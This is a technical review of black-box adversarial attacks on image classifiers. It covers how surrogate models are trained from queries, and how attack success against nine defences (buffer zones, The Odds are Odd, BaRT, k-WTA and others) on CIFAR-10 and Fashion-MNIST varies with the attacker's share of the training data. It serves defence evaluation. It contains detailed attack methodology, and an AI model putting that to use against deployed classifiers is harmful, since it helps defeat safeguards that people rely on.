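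| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

With a neural-network surrogate, increasing the number of queries from 800 to 6,400 raised the attack's success rate against Google's classifier by almost 13 percentage points, with no additional real images.

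If queries are free, an attacker with 500 images has no reason to stop at 4,000 queries and would run more rounds. The sweep fixes N at 4, which makes this attacker look weaker than they are. In that case the sweep doesn't fairly measure the value of data, even though each real image gives the attacker another starting point for queries.

One remedy is to give the attacker the same query budget at every data share. With a budget of 50,000 on CIFAR-10, the attacker with the full set can label every real image once and make no synthetic ones, while the attacker with 1% labels 500 real images and 49,500 synthetic ones. Doubling rarely lands on a chosen total, but the refinements in the table's middle row include a way round this. After the first σ augmentations, the attacker extends only κ randomly chosen images each time. Starting from n images, ρ augmentations then take

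n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

queries instead of n · 2^ρ. For 100 images, ten augmentations, σ = 3 and κ = 400, that is 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. An attacker with 500 images could use up the budget of 50,000 with σ = 3, κ = 2,000 and 26 augmentations.

A fixed query budget also has a drawback, because an attacker with less data relies much more on synthetic images, some of them many steps from any real one. Varying data and queries separately on a grid makes their effects easier to tell apart. Each cell below shows the number of queries per real image.

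| Real images | 4,000 queries | 40,000 queries | 400,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 50,000 (100%) | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 |

A sweep with N = 4 covers only the diagonal of eights. Reading down a column shows the effect of more data at a fixed number of queries, and reading along a row shows that of more queries. Where a cell is below 1, the attacker can query only some of their images and has to use the original labels for the rest. The evaluator should train every surrogate until it stops improving. Otherwise, a surrogate that got 6,250 weight updates may do worse than one that got 625,000 only because its training ended too early.

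### When the target returns a null label

Two of the nine defences, buffer zones and a statistical test called The Odds are Odd, can answer a query with a null label. Mahmood and colleagues have the attacker discard every image that gets one. The surrogate has only the ten ordinary classes, so it has no output to train for the null label and no Jacobian row to give a direction for altering such an image.

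Detection therefore stops some adversarial examples during the attack and, before that, leaves the surrogate with less training data. If the target accepts all 500 of the attacker's real images but rejects half of the synthetic ones, the set grows by half in each round instead of doubling, and the last round has about 1,690 labelled points instead of 4,000. The attacker still makes 2,875 queries to get them. The missing points are probably among the most useful, because the buffer-zone defence returns a null label when its networks disagree, which tends to happen near the boundaries that the surrogate is meant to copy. An attacker who knows the true labels of the real images can use those when the target rejects an image, but synthetic images have no other source of labels.

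Mahmood and colleagues do not add an eleventh class for the null label to the surrogate because an untargeted attack, which looks for any wrong label, might then settle on the null label. That counts as a failure against the target, so the attacker would have to change the attack's objective to exclude it. They leave open whether the extra work would improve the attack.

An earlier experiment suggests that a small share of the data might be enough to train a surrogate, at least for an attacker who sees more than labels. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked SafetyNet, a defence that attaches a detector to a digit classifier. They trained two surrogates on the classifier's scores and a third on the detector's scores, then used the surrogates to look for images that fool the classifier and pass the detector. The attack succeeded on 98% of the images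 they tried. Papernot and colleagues' algorithm, starting from 150 images, never succeeded against the same defence.

The separate surrogate for the detector avoids the problem with the eleventh class. But a score shows how close an image came to rejection, while a null label shows only that the target rejected it. Hashemi and colleagues also checked each candidate against the real target as they refined it, which the other attack did not do. Their result suggests that null labels are worth using, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could learn from the labels alone.

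### Where the method fails with little data

After four rounds, the attacker with 1% of CIFAR-10 has 4,000 labelled points, but they are only 500 photographs in eight versions each. Augmentation doesn't add new views of the objects, such as a ship seen from another angle. The surrogate can fit all eight versions by memorising the photograph, and it then learns little that helps it classify the test images the attacker wants to alter. With 100% of the data, seven-eighths of the set is still synthetic, but it is derived from 50,000 different photographs.

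The synthetic images also move away from real ones quickly. One step of λ = 0.1 changes each pixel value by twice the bound that Mahmood and colleagues set for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, and three steps can change it by six times the bound. The surrogate therefore learns how the target behaves at distances the attack will never use. Smaller steps would keep the images closer to real ones, but the target would more often return the label the attacker already had. Larger steps lowered the success rate in the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues, from 22.35% to 10.82% at ε = 0.25 when λ was raised from 0.1 to 0.3.

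A surrogate that agrees poorly with the target can still be useful for an attack. In the traffic-sign experiment, the surrogate that started from 500 images reached an accuracy of only 60.12%, compared with 71.42% for those that started from 1,000, but its adversarial examples fooled the target about as often or more often. Papernot and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. An evaluator therefore has to run the attack to find out whether a small share of the data is enough.

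On harder images and against defended targets, small starting sets have done much worse. Hashemi and colleagues ran the algorithm with 150 CIFAR-10 images, about 15 per class, against an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. The attack succeeded 1% of the time at ε = 8/255. It succeeded 69% of the time at 64/255, but people would also struggle to recognise images changed that much.

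MulDef, another defence, answers each query with one of several networks chosen at random. Its designers reported an attack success rate of about 27% on CIFAR-10 for an attacker with 150 images and five rounds. In their buffer-zone paper, Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker the full training set, and the success rate was 63%. Some of the difference comes from the attack method, because the 27% is for FGSM and the 63% is for the best of several methods, but the original test clearly made MulDef look stronger than it was.

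### Collecting real images instead

An attacker who can gather more real images may not need synthetic ones. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) tested such an attacker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The defence averages the outputs of 12 networks, each trained on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or compression. The attacker had between 1,000 and 5,000 images, in steps of 1,000, made one query per image, and trained a surrogate with the same architecture and training settings as the original model.

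The attack's success rate rose with the budget, with or without the defence. Averaged over the five budgets, adversarial examples at ε = 0.05 fooled the undefended network 72.24% of the time and the defended one 60.24%. At ε = 0.01, the figures were 11.44% and 7.84%. The budgets correspond in size to data shares of 2% to 10%, but the images came from the test set, so none of them were in the target's training data.

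Data and queries increase together here as well, though the queries may have contributed very little. Meng and colleagues gave the attacker only images that the target classified correctly. If the target returned only its predicted class, every label the attacker received was correct, and the surrogate could learn nothing from the labels about mistakes specific to the defence. In that case, the attack is close to a pure black-box attack, and the rise with the budget comes mainly from having more images. The selection also gave the attacker an unrealistically tidy dataset, with between 10 and 50 images of every class. An attacker collecting their own images would also have had to query the target with images it misclassified, and those would have shown where the defence differs from an ordinary classifier.

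### Adding noise and using scores

Hashemi and colleagues, whose main concern was defences with gradient masking, went the other way, with few images and very many queries. Their attacker needs only the images they intend to alter, which every attacker has anyway. They make many copies of each, add random noise of various strengths, and record the target's scores for all the copies. They then train the surrogate to reproduce the scores by minimising

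L = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ [Zⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − Ẑⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ)]²,

where m is the number of noisy copies, k the number of classes and rᵢ the noise added to image xᵢ. Zⱼ and Ẑⱼ are the target's and the surrogate's scores for class j, taken before the networks convert them into probabilities.

Noise works here, although it failed for Papernot and colleagues. It probably works because it is added to real images and because the attacker sees scores. A little noise rarely changes the label the classifier gives a clear image, so an attacker who saw only hard labels would mostly get the same answer. The scores change slightly each time, and the surrogate learns from these changes which directions lower the correct class's score.

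In a test on an undefended digit classifier, Hashemi and colleagues trained a surrogate on 2,100 noisy copies of each of 100 images. Its adversarial examples needed an average perturbation of 1.57 (the square root of the summed squared changes), compared with 1.25 for a white-box attack. When the copies had no noise, the average was 3.10. But a target without randomness gives identical copies identical scores, so the surrogate trained without noise learned from 100 distinct answers, while the one trained with noise learned from up to 210,000. The difference therefore reflects the extra answers as much as the noise.

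Against the network with thermometer encoding, the attack by Hashemi and colleagues succeeded on all 100 images they tried, with an average perturbation of 2.79. The algorithm of Papernot and colleagues succeeded on 14%, with an average perturbation of 5.12. But Hashemi and colleagues trained four surrogates, each on eight noisy copies of the 10,000 test images, for a total of 320,000 sets of scores. They then checked candidates against the target at every step, up to 1,800 times per image. An attacker with 150 images, hard labels and a single attempt has far less to work with. The better result shows how dangerous an attacker with almost no training data can be when the target answers queries freely, but it doesn't prove that noise is a better way to choose those queries.

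The method did less well against Defense-GAN, succeeding on 80% of the 15 images tried. Defense-GAN's generator removes much of the noise before the image reaches the classifier, so the scores vary less and the surrogate learns less from them. Hashemi and colleagues then trained a surrogate on noisy test images with their ordinary labels, without querying the target. This simpler version still checked candidates against the target while refining them, and it succeeded on all 100 images.

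## Nine defences against five strengths of attacker

Defense-GAN, MulDef and buffer zones were each originally tested against an attacker with one fixed amount of data. Mahmood and colleagues instead attacked each of nine defences five times, with an attacker who held 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training set. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before with an adaptive black-box attack. The results cover defences from 2018 to 2020. Mahmood and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial training because it can be combined with almost any of the nine, which would make it hard to tell how much each defence contributes on its own.

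### The experiment

The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, which classified 92.78% of unaltered test images correctly. The undefended Fashion-MNIST classifier was a VGG16, an older and simpler design, which classified 93.56% correctly. Mahmood and colleagues built almost every defence around these two networks, so differences between the results should mostly reflect the defences.

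The attacker with 1% of the training data had 500 images from CIFAR-10 or 600 from Fashion-MNIST. At every share of the data, the attacker used Papernot and colleagues' algorithm to train a surrogate on labels from the target. The surrogate was much smaller than the target, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before the output. An adaptive attack needs a new surrogate for each target. Each dataset had 14 targets, counting variants of the defences and the undefended network, so the two datasets and five attacker strengths required 140 surrogates.

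The attacker ran six methods on each surrogate, in targeted and untargeted form: FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM, the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and the elastic-net attack (EAD). The last two search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. The bound ε was 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, with pixel values spanning a range of length 1.

Mahmood and colleagues mention 1,000 test images per defence in one experiment, and their other success rates are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with the same number. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The tables give a single result for each combination, so they don't show how much the result would change with a surrogate trained on a different sample.

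### How the defences work

Four of the defences change the image before classifying it. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of operations, such as swirling, zooming, adding noise or removing colour, in random order and at random strengths. The defender retrains the classifier on images transformed this way. The number in a name such as BaRT-4 is the number of transformations. ComDefend uses one network to compress the image from 24 bits per pixel to 12 and a second to reconstruct it, with some noise added in between. Feature Distillation is a form of JPEG compression that removes most detail from the frequencies that matter least to the classifier. The Distribution Classifier makes many randomly resized and padded copies of the image and classifies each one. A second, small classifier then chooses the final label from the distribution of the results.

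Three defences combine several networks. Ensemble Diversity, usually called ADP, trains three networks together and penalises them for giving similar scores to the wrong classes, so an input that fools one is less likely to fool the others. Error Correcting Output Codes (ECOC) assigns each class a string of 32 code values, and four networks jointly predict the string. The strings differ in many places, so an attacker has to change many outputs to turn one class into another. Buffer Zones (BUZz) gives each network its own secret transformation of the image and returns a null label unless all the networks agree. BUZz-2 has two networks and BUZz-8 has eight.

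The Odds are Odd (Odds) is a statistical test that adds random noise to 256 copies of the image and measures how the classifier's scores shift. If the shift is typical of adversarial examples, the defence returns a null label. The last defence, k-Winner-Take-All (k-WTA), changes the network so that only the k largest values in each layer pass through and the rest become zero. This makes the output jump as the input changes, which masks the gradient.

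### Results on CIFAR-10

The appendix of Mahmood and colleagues gives each defence's accuracy as a difference from that of the undefended network. At 100% of the training data, for example, the undefended network classified 25.9% of the untargeted MIM examples correctly. BUZz-8 did 66.7 percentage points better, at 92.6%, so the attack success rate was 7.4%. The table below converts all the untargeted MIM results to attack success rates, in percent. The last column is for the pure black-box attack, which uses all the training data but no queries.

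| Target | Clean accuracy | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 20.7 | 40.3 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 74.1 | 61.6 |
| BUZz-8 | 76 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| BUZz-2 | 85 | 10.4 | 17.2 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Odds | 71 | 10.3 | 24.2 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| BaRT-1 | 86 | 10.4 | 31.4 | 52.3 | 57.9 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| BaRT-4 | 75 | 26.7 | 47.5 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
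| BaRT-7 | 61 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 62.5 |
| BaRT-10 | 49 | 53.2 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| Feature Distillation | 71 | 24.3 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| ComDefend | 88 | 9.8 | 32.5 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Distribution Classifier | 83 | 20.0 | 51.5 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 75.1 | 60.0 |
| ECOC | 89 | 6.7 | 58.6 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 61.9 |
| ADP | 94 | 26.9 | 58.8 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 |
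| k-WTA | 87 | 22.5 | 66.1 | 81.5 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 61.5 |

More data helped the attacker against almost every target. Against the undefended network, the success rate rose from 20.7% with 500 photographs to 74.1% with all 50,000. The largest increases were against ECOC, from 6.7% to 77.1%, and k-WTA, from 22.5% to 86.5%.

BUZz-8 held up best at every share of the training data. The original test of buffer zones gave the attacker the full training set, so it did not show whether keeping the data secret would strengthen the defence. Secrecy does strengthen it, since an attacker with 500 photographs succeeded on about 7 images in 1,000, compared with 74 for an attacker with the full set, though the defence was already strong against the latter.

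For the attacker with 25% of the data, eight of the 13 defended targets were easier to fool than the undefended network. The gap was largest for k-WTA, at 66.1% against 40.3% for the undefended network. Testing only the attacker with 1% of the data would have hidden some of these weaknesses. ECOC ranked second against that attacker, behind BUZz-8, but ninth against the attacker with 25%.

BaRT-10 is the only target against which more data made little difference, mainly because it makes so many mistakes by itself. C&W perturbations computed on the 1% surrogate fooled the undefended network only 0.5% of the time, but BaRT-10 got 44.4% of the same images wrong. Its random transformations therefore probably account for most of its 53.2% under MIM at the same data share.

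### Results on Fashion-MNIST

On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker gained nearly all of the benefit by 25%.

| Target | Clean accuracy | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| BUZz-8 | 78 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| BUZz-2 | 85 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 20.2 |
| BaRT-6 | 78 | 49.9 | 65.7 | 63.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 53.1 |
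| BaRT-4 | 83 | 45.8 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 50.0 |
| BaRT-8 | 71 | 55.5 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 54.1 |
| BaRT-1 | 90 | 35.0 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| ComDefend | 93 | 40.2 | 77.6 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 58.9 |
| ECOC | 92 | 48.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 56.4 |
| Odds | 75 | 46.0 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.5 | 63.4 |
| ADP | 95 | 51.7 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 67.9 |
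| Distribution Classifier | 93 | 55.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 62.3 |
| Feature Distillation | 85 | 67.5 | 93.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 63.8 |
| k-WTA | 93 | 47.6 | 89.1 | 92.8 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 63.7 |

The attacker fooled the undefended network about half the time with 600 pictures and 86.5% of the time with 15,000. The next 45,000 pictures added only about two percentage points. Against most of the defences, the success rate also rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Against BaRT-6, it fell from 65.7% with 15,000 pictures to 58.3% with all 60,000.

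One row of the published tables should be read with caution. At the 25% share, Mahmood and colleagues list k-WTA's clean accuracy as 85.16 points below that of the undefended network, compared with half a point at the other four shares. That would put it at about 8%, worse than guessing among ten classes. The C&W and EAD figures in the same row are 28 to 44 points below the undefended network, compared with at most five points at other shares, so the error may affect more than one mistyped cell. The MIM result of 89.1% fits its neighbours, but no conclusion should depend on it.

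### Why the datasets may differ

The simplest explanation is that Fashion-MNIST is easier to learn. Its pictures show single items of clothing in greyscale, and two T-shirts look much more alike than two photographs of birds. A surrogate can therefore learn the classes from fewer examples, and after a certain point more examples improve it little.

The attack was also easier because ε was twice as large. A large perturbation can succeed even if its direction is only roughly right, so a crude surrogate may be enough. The harder, targeted attacks support this, because their success rate against the undefended Fashion-MNIST network levelled off later. Targeted MIM succeeded 12.4% of the time with 1% of the training data, 46.2% with 25%, 52.1% with 50%, 57.7% with 75% and 54.0% with 100%.

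The surrogate was also closer in architecture to VGG16 than to ResNet56. It is a plain stack of convolutional layers, as is most of VGG16, while ResNet56 has shortcuts that carry information past groups of layers. Mahmood and colleagues used randomly varied versions of the training images to train the CIFAR-10 target, but not the Fashion-MNIST target or the surrogates. The step size λ for synthetic images also differed: it was twice ε on CIFAR-10 but equal to ε on Fashion-MNIST.

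The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the factors behind them all changed together. Repeating the Fashion-MNIST attacks with ε = 0.05, using the surrogates already trained, would isolate the effect of the perturbation size with little extra compute.

### MIM was not always the strongest attack

Mahmood and colleagues focus on untargeted MIM when they discuss data shares because it did best against the undefended networks. That holds for the attacker with all the data, but their tables show that the attacker with 1% did better with FGSM, the simple one-step method. The table gives the success rates against the undefended networks.

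| Dataset and method | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 24.9 | 44.9 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MIM | 20.7 | 40.3 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 74.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 71.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MIM | 52.5 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 88.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM's success rate is 18.5 points higher than MIM's when the attacker has 1% of the training data, or 600 pictures. An owner who looked only at the MIM results would conclude that this attacker succeeds about half the time, when the true figure is at least 71%. FGSM also did better than MIM against some defences. At 1%, it fooled BUZz-2 18.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for MIM, and Feature Distillation 80.9% of the time, compared with 67.5% for MIM.

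A likely reason is the overfitting that Dong and colleagues described, since a surrogate trained on 600 pictures probably has more peculiarities to overfit than one trained on 60,000. Using MIM alone exaggerates the benefit of more data. As the attacker's share of the training data grows from 1% to 100%, the success rate on Fashion-MNIST rises by 36 points with MIM, by less than 6 with FGSM, and by about 18 if the attacker uses the best of the six methods at each share. A sweep should therefore report the strongest attack at each share.

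C&W and EAD did badly everywhere. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, their untargeted versions succeeded at most 1.6% of the time, whatever share of the training data the attacker held. Both attacks look for a perturbation just large enough to fool the surrogate, and such a perturbation rarely fools a different network.

### All the data but no queries

Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the pure black-box attacker succeeded 61.6% of the time, about as often as the adaptive attacker with 75% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, the pure attacker succeeded 64.9% of the time and the adaptive attacker with only 25% of the data succeeded 86.5% of the time, so being able to query the target helped more there than having the other 75% of the data.

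The benefit of querying an undefended network probably comes mainly from the synthetic images. A network trained for many epochs usually gives its own training images their original labels, so the attacker learns little from relabelling them. But with synthetic images added, the adaptive attacker who starts with 15,000 Fashion-MNIST images has 120,000 labelled points, twice as many as the pure attacker. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from having more points and how much from learning about the target's decision boundaries through its labels.

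In the journal version of the study, Mahmood and colleagues compare the pure and adaptive attacks on Fashion-MNIST, giving both attackers all the training data. The adaptive attack did better by at least 20 points against seven of the nine defences: k-WTA, Feature Distillation, the Distribution Classifier, ADP, Odds, ComDefend and ECOC. Its lead was 5 to 15 points against the versions of BaRT and about 7 against BUZz-2. The pure attack did slightly better only against BUZz-8. They suggest that null labels left the adaptive attacker short of training data.

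On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack again did better against k-WTA and ADP, by about 25 and 24 points. But the pure attack did as well or better against five targets: BaRT-7, BaRT-10, Feature Distillation, BUZz-2 and BUZz-8. This conflicts with the earlier buffer-zone paper, in which Mahmood and colleagues reported that the pure attack was never stronger than the adaptive attack.

Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of test images. Feature Distillation has a clean accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10. C&W perturbations hardly transfer, so its accuracy against them should be close to its accuracy on the same images without any attack. Its accuracy against C&W was 68% in the pure test but 97% in the adaptive test with all the data. Most likely, the adaptive test used only images that each defence had classified correctly before the attack, whereas the pure test used the same images for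 every target. The success rates for the pure attack would then include images that the target would have misclassified without any attack.

If so, the pure attack is weaker than the tables suggest. Assuming that the undefended CIFAR-10 network would also misclassify the altered versions of the 7.2% of images it gets wrong anyway, the success rate on the rest is

(61.6 − 7.2) / (100 − 7.2) ≈ 59%,

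which falls between the adaptive attacks with 50% and 75% of the data. For Feature Distillation the same correction lowers 60.6% to about 45%, well below the adaptive attack's 60.3%. It can't be applied to BaRT in the same way, because BaRT's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but its low clean accuracy could easily explain why the pure attack seemed stronger.

The correction explains much less for BUZz-8. This defence returns a null label for most of the images it fails to classify correctly, and null labels count as failures for the attacker. Against C&W in the pure test, it gave a wrong class to only 0.2% of images. A shortage of training data for the surrogate therefore remains a plausible reason why querying this defence did not help. An attacker who can use either method should try both.

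### What Mahmood and colleagues concluded

Mahmood and colleagues base their main conclusion on the results for the attacker who holds all the training data. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy on adversarial examples by less than 25 percentage points against every attack. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST.

Every larger gain came with a loss of clean accuracy. BUZz-8 lost 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST, and BaRT-6 lost 15 on Fashion-MNIST. Odds lost 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, where its average gain over the five shares was only about two points. BUZz-2 had the best trade-off: it lost about eight points on either dataset and still held the full-data attacker's success rate to 25% and 27%.

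The conclusion about buffer zones is secure, but the one about Odds is less so. When the attacker's share of the training data rose from 75% to 100%, attack success against the undefended CIFAR-10 network jumped by 13.3 points, while it changed by less than four points against every defended target. Odds's gain over the undefended network therefore grew from 19.6 points to 31.9, although attack success against Odds itself hardly moved, from 41.2% to 42.2%. The same jump explains why Mahmood and colleagues found that BaRT and Feature Distillation improved on the undefended CIFAR-10 network mainly at 100%. The gains at 100% all depend on a single surrogate, trained on all the data with labels from the undefended network. If that surrogate happened to turn out unusually well, these gains are all too large, and a few repeated runs would show whether it did.

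Mahmood and colleagues see two recurring features among the defences that did well. BUZz and Odds return null labels, which deprive the adaptive attacker of training data. BUZz and BaRT transform images so heavily that the classifier has to be retrained. More transformation doesn't always help, as BaRT-8 did no better than BaRT-4 or BaRT-6 on Fashion-MNIST.

Mahmood and colleagues attribute BaRT's poor results on CIFAR-10 to the choice of transformations, which have to suit the dataset. Ten transformations lowered clean accuracy there by 44 points. Odds depends on the assumption that a test built for one kind of adversarial example will also catch others. Because its designers expected small perturbations, Mahmood and colleagues calibrated it with white-box PGD examples whose ε was only 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.015 for Fashion-MNIST. The attacks in the comparison used perturbations ten times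 as large on CIFAR-10 and nearly seven times as large on Fashion-MNIST, so the test may have failed partly because it was calibrated on much smaller ones.

Some of the other explanations fit one dataset better than the other. Mahmood and colleagues argue that the Distribution Classifier should be about as easy to fool as the original network because it leaves the convolutional layers almost unchanged. On Fashion-MNIST, the defended and undefended networks stayed within four points of each other, but on CIFAR-10 the defended version was 11 to 12 points easier to fool at 25%, 50% and 75%. They also suggest that ComDefend's extra networks make the target more complex and so harder to imitate. That fits its modest average gain of 8.8 points on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 ComDefend was easier to fool than the undefended network at 50% and 75%.

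On CIFAR-10, k-WTA did worse than the undefended network, and the explanation Mahmood and colleagues give is not convincing. They describe it as only slightly worse and blame its lower clean accuracy, which they trace to different software. But clean accuracy was only about five points lower, while the attack succeeded 24 to 26 points more often when the attacker held 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data. If the adaptive test used only images that the target had classified correctly, the lower clean accuracy should have had little effect on the result.

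ADP shows a similar weakness, and Mahmood and colleagues say they cannot explain it. In the pure attack, both defences were about as easy to fool as the undefended network, so the extra weakness appears only when the attacker trains on their labels. The decision boundaries of these two defences may be easier for the small surrogate to copy. Measuring how often each surrogate gives new images the same labels as its target would be a simple test.

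### Tests of newer defences

Mahmood's group also used the adaptive attack on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports results only for CIFAR-10 and the attacker with 100% of the data, because the attack needed so much computation. The surrogate was a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Convolutional surrogates did less well against the paper's defence, which combines several models.

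A pretrained surrogate would complicate any sweep over data shares, because an attacker with such a model and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs might do far better than the 1% attacker in the nine-defence comparison. Computation is less of an obstacle at small shares, since an attack with 1% of the data needs about a hundredth of the queries and training steps of a full-data attack. Evaluators without the compute for a full sweep could still run its lower end, where the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST results changed most.

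*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, treats the amount of data as an adjustable part of the method. It notes that the original attack by Papernot and colleagues used 0.3% of the training data, while the adaptive version uses 1% to 100%. Even the weakest attacker in the nine-defence comparison therefore had more than three times as much data as the original attack, which many designers had used.

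Research on newer defences has paid more attention to the type of surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) applied 13 black-box attacks to an adversarially trained ResNet50, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Most of the attacks used a single larger network with ordinary training as the surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared ordinary and defended surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, defended surrogates worked better against defended targets, as Awad and colleagues also found, and ordinary ones worked better against undefended targets. Defended surrogates had a large advantage in the four attacks that did best against defended targets.

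In the nine-defence comparison, the surrogate learns the target's labels but is otherwise trained normally. Such a surrogate might do badly against an adversarially trained target whatever share of the training data the attacker holds, and an evaluator could mistake the resulting flat curve for proof that the attacker's data doesn't matter. Anyone extending the sweep to adversarial training should therefore also run it with at least one adversarially trained surrogate.

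The same applies to purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation from an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between purifiers and between robust classifiers, mostly with 500 images that every surrogate and target had classified correctly before the attack. According to the paper, an unsuitable surrogate can lead the attacker to rely on pixels that the target will smooth over or ignore. More training data would not necessarily correct this, because the problem is the kind of model the attacker has chosen.

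*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tests whether attacks still transfer when the surrogate and target were trained under different conditions. Its attacker knows nothing about the target's dataset and has to put together their own. It finds that creating data for the surrogate can make the attack less effective. None of the attackers in the nine-defence comparison had this problem, because they all held some of the target's own training images, even if only 1%.

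## Reading a defence's curve across data shares

Each defence's curve plots the attack success rate against the attacker's share of the training data. A steadily rising curve means that the defence weakens as the attacker gets more data. Other shapes are easier to misread, partly because of the measure that Mahmood and colleagues use to compare defences.

### Improvement over no defence

Their measure is the improvement in defence accuracy,

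A = D − V,

where D is the accuracy of the defended target on adversarial examples and V is that of the undefended network under the same kind of attack. A positive A means that the defence helped. The measure works well for comparing defences at one data share, because V is then the same for all of them.

V also changes with the attacker's share of the data. D cannot exceed 100%, so A cannot exceed 1 − V, the attack success rate against the undefended network. A weak attacker rarely fools that network, which leaves little room for improvement. Against untargeted MIM on CIFAR-10, BUZz-8 gains 20.0 percentage points out of a possible 20.7 when the attacker has 1% of the data, and 66.7 out of 74.1 when the attacker has all of it. The defence's protection is therefore more complete at 1%, although its gain is smaller.

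Mahmood and colleagues describe BUZz-2's gain of 10.3 points at 1% as "quite small", though it is half of the maximum. They count an improvement as significant only above 25 points, which no defence could have reached against this attacker. Their rule of thumb partly allows for this problem. Under it, a gain of 10 points may be good when V is about 85%, but a defence should gain at least 25 points when V is about 40%. Gains of 10 and 25 points would prevent 67% and 42% of the successful attacks respectively, so the rule requires more complete protection against weaker attacks.

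A simple remedy is to divide the gain by its maximum:

A / (1 − V) = 1 − (1 − D) / (1 − V).

The right-hand side is one minus the ratio of the two attack success rates, and has the same form as the usual formula for vaccine efficacy. It is the net proportion of successful attacks that the defence prevents. The table shows A in percentage points for untargeted MIM on CIFAR-10, with A/(1 − V) in brackets.

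| | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gain | 20.7 | 40.3 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 74.1 |
| BUZz-8 | 20.0 (97%) | 37.4 (93%) | 52.1 (91%) | 55.0 (90%) | 66.7 (90%) |
| BUZz-2 | 10.3 (50%) | 23.1 (57%) | 31.6 (55%) | 34.4 (57%) | 49.3 (67%) |
| Odds | 10.4 (50%) | 16.1 (40%) | 18.5 (32%) | 19.6 (32%) | 31.9 (43%) |
| ECOC | 14.0 (68%) | −18.3 (−45%) | −14.5 (−25%) | −16.3 (−27%) | −3.0 (−4%) |
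| k-WTA | −1.8 (−9%) | −25.8 (−64%) | −24.1 (−42%) | −24.3 (−40%) | −12.4 (−17%) |

Odds improves steadily on A as the attacker gets more data, but the proportion of attacks it prevents falls until the attacker has 50% of the data and recovers only at 100%.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the attack rarely works. With 1% of the training data, untargeted C&W fooled the undefended network on 5 images in 1,000, ECOC on 3 and k-WTA on 13. By the ratio, ECOC prevented 40% of attacks and k-WTA scored −160%, but these figures reflect differences of only two and eight images. Evaluators should therefore report both success rates alongside the ratio.

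For some defences, Mahmood and colleagues give averages over the five shares. These are harder to justify because they depend on which shares the evaluator happened to test and can hide a change of sign. ECOC's average gain on CIFAR-10 is −7.6 points, although it did well at 1%.

### Crossing curves

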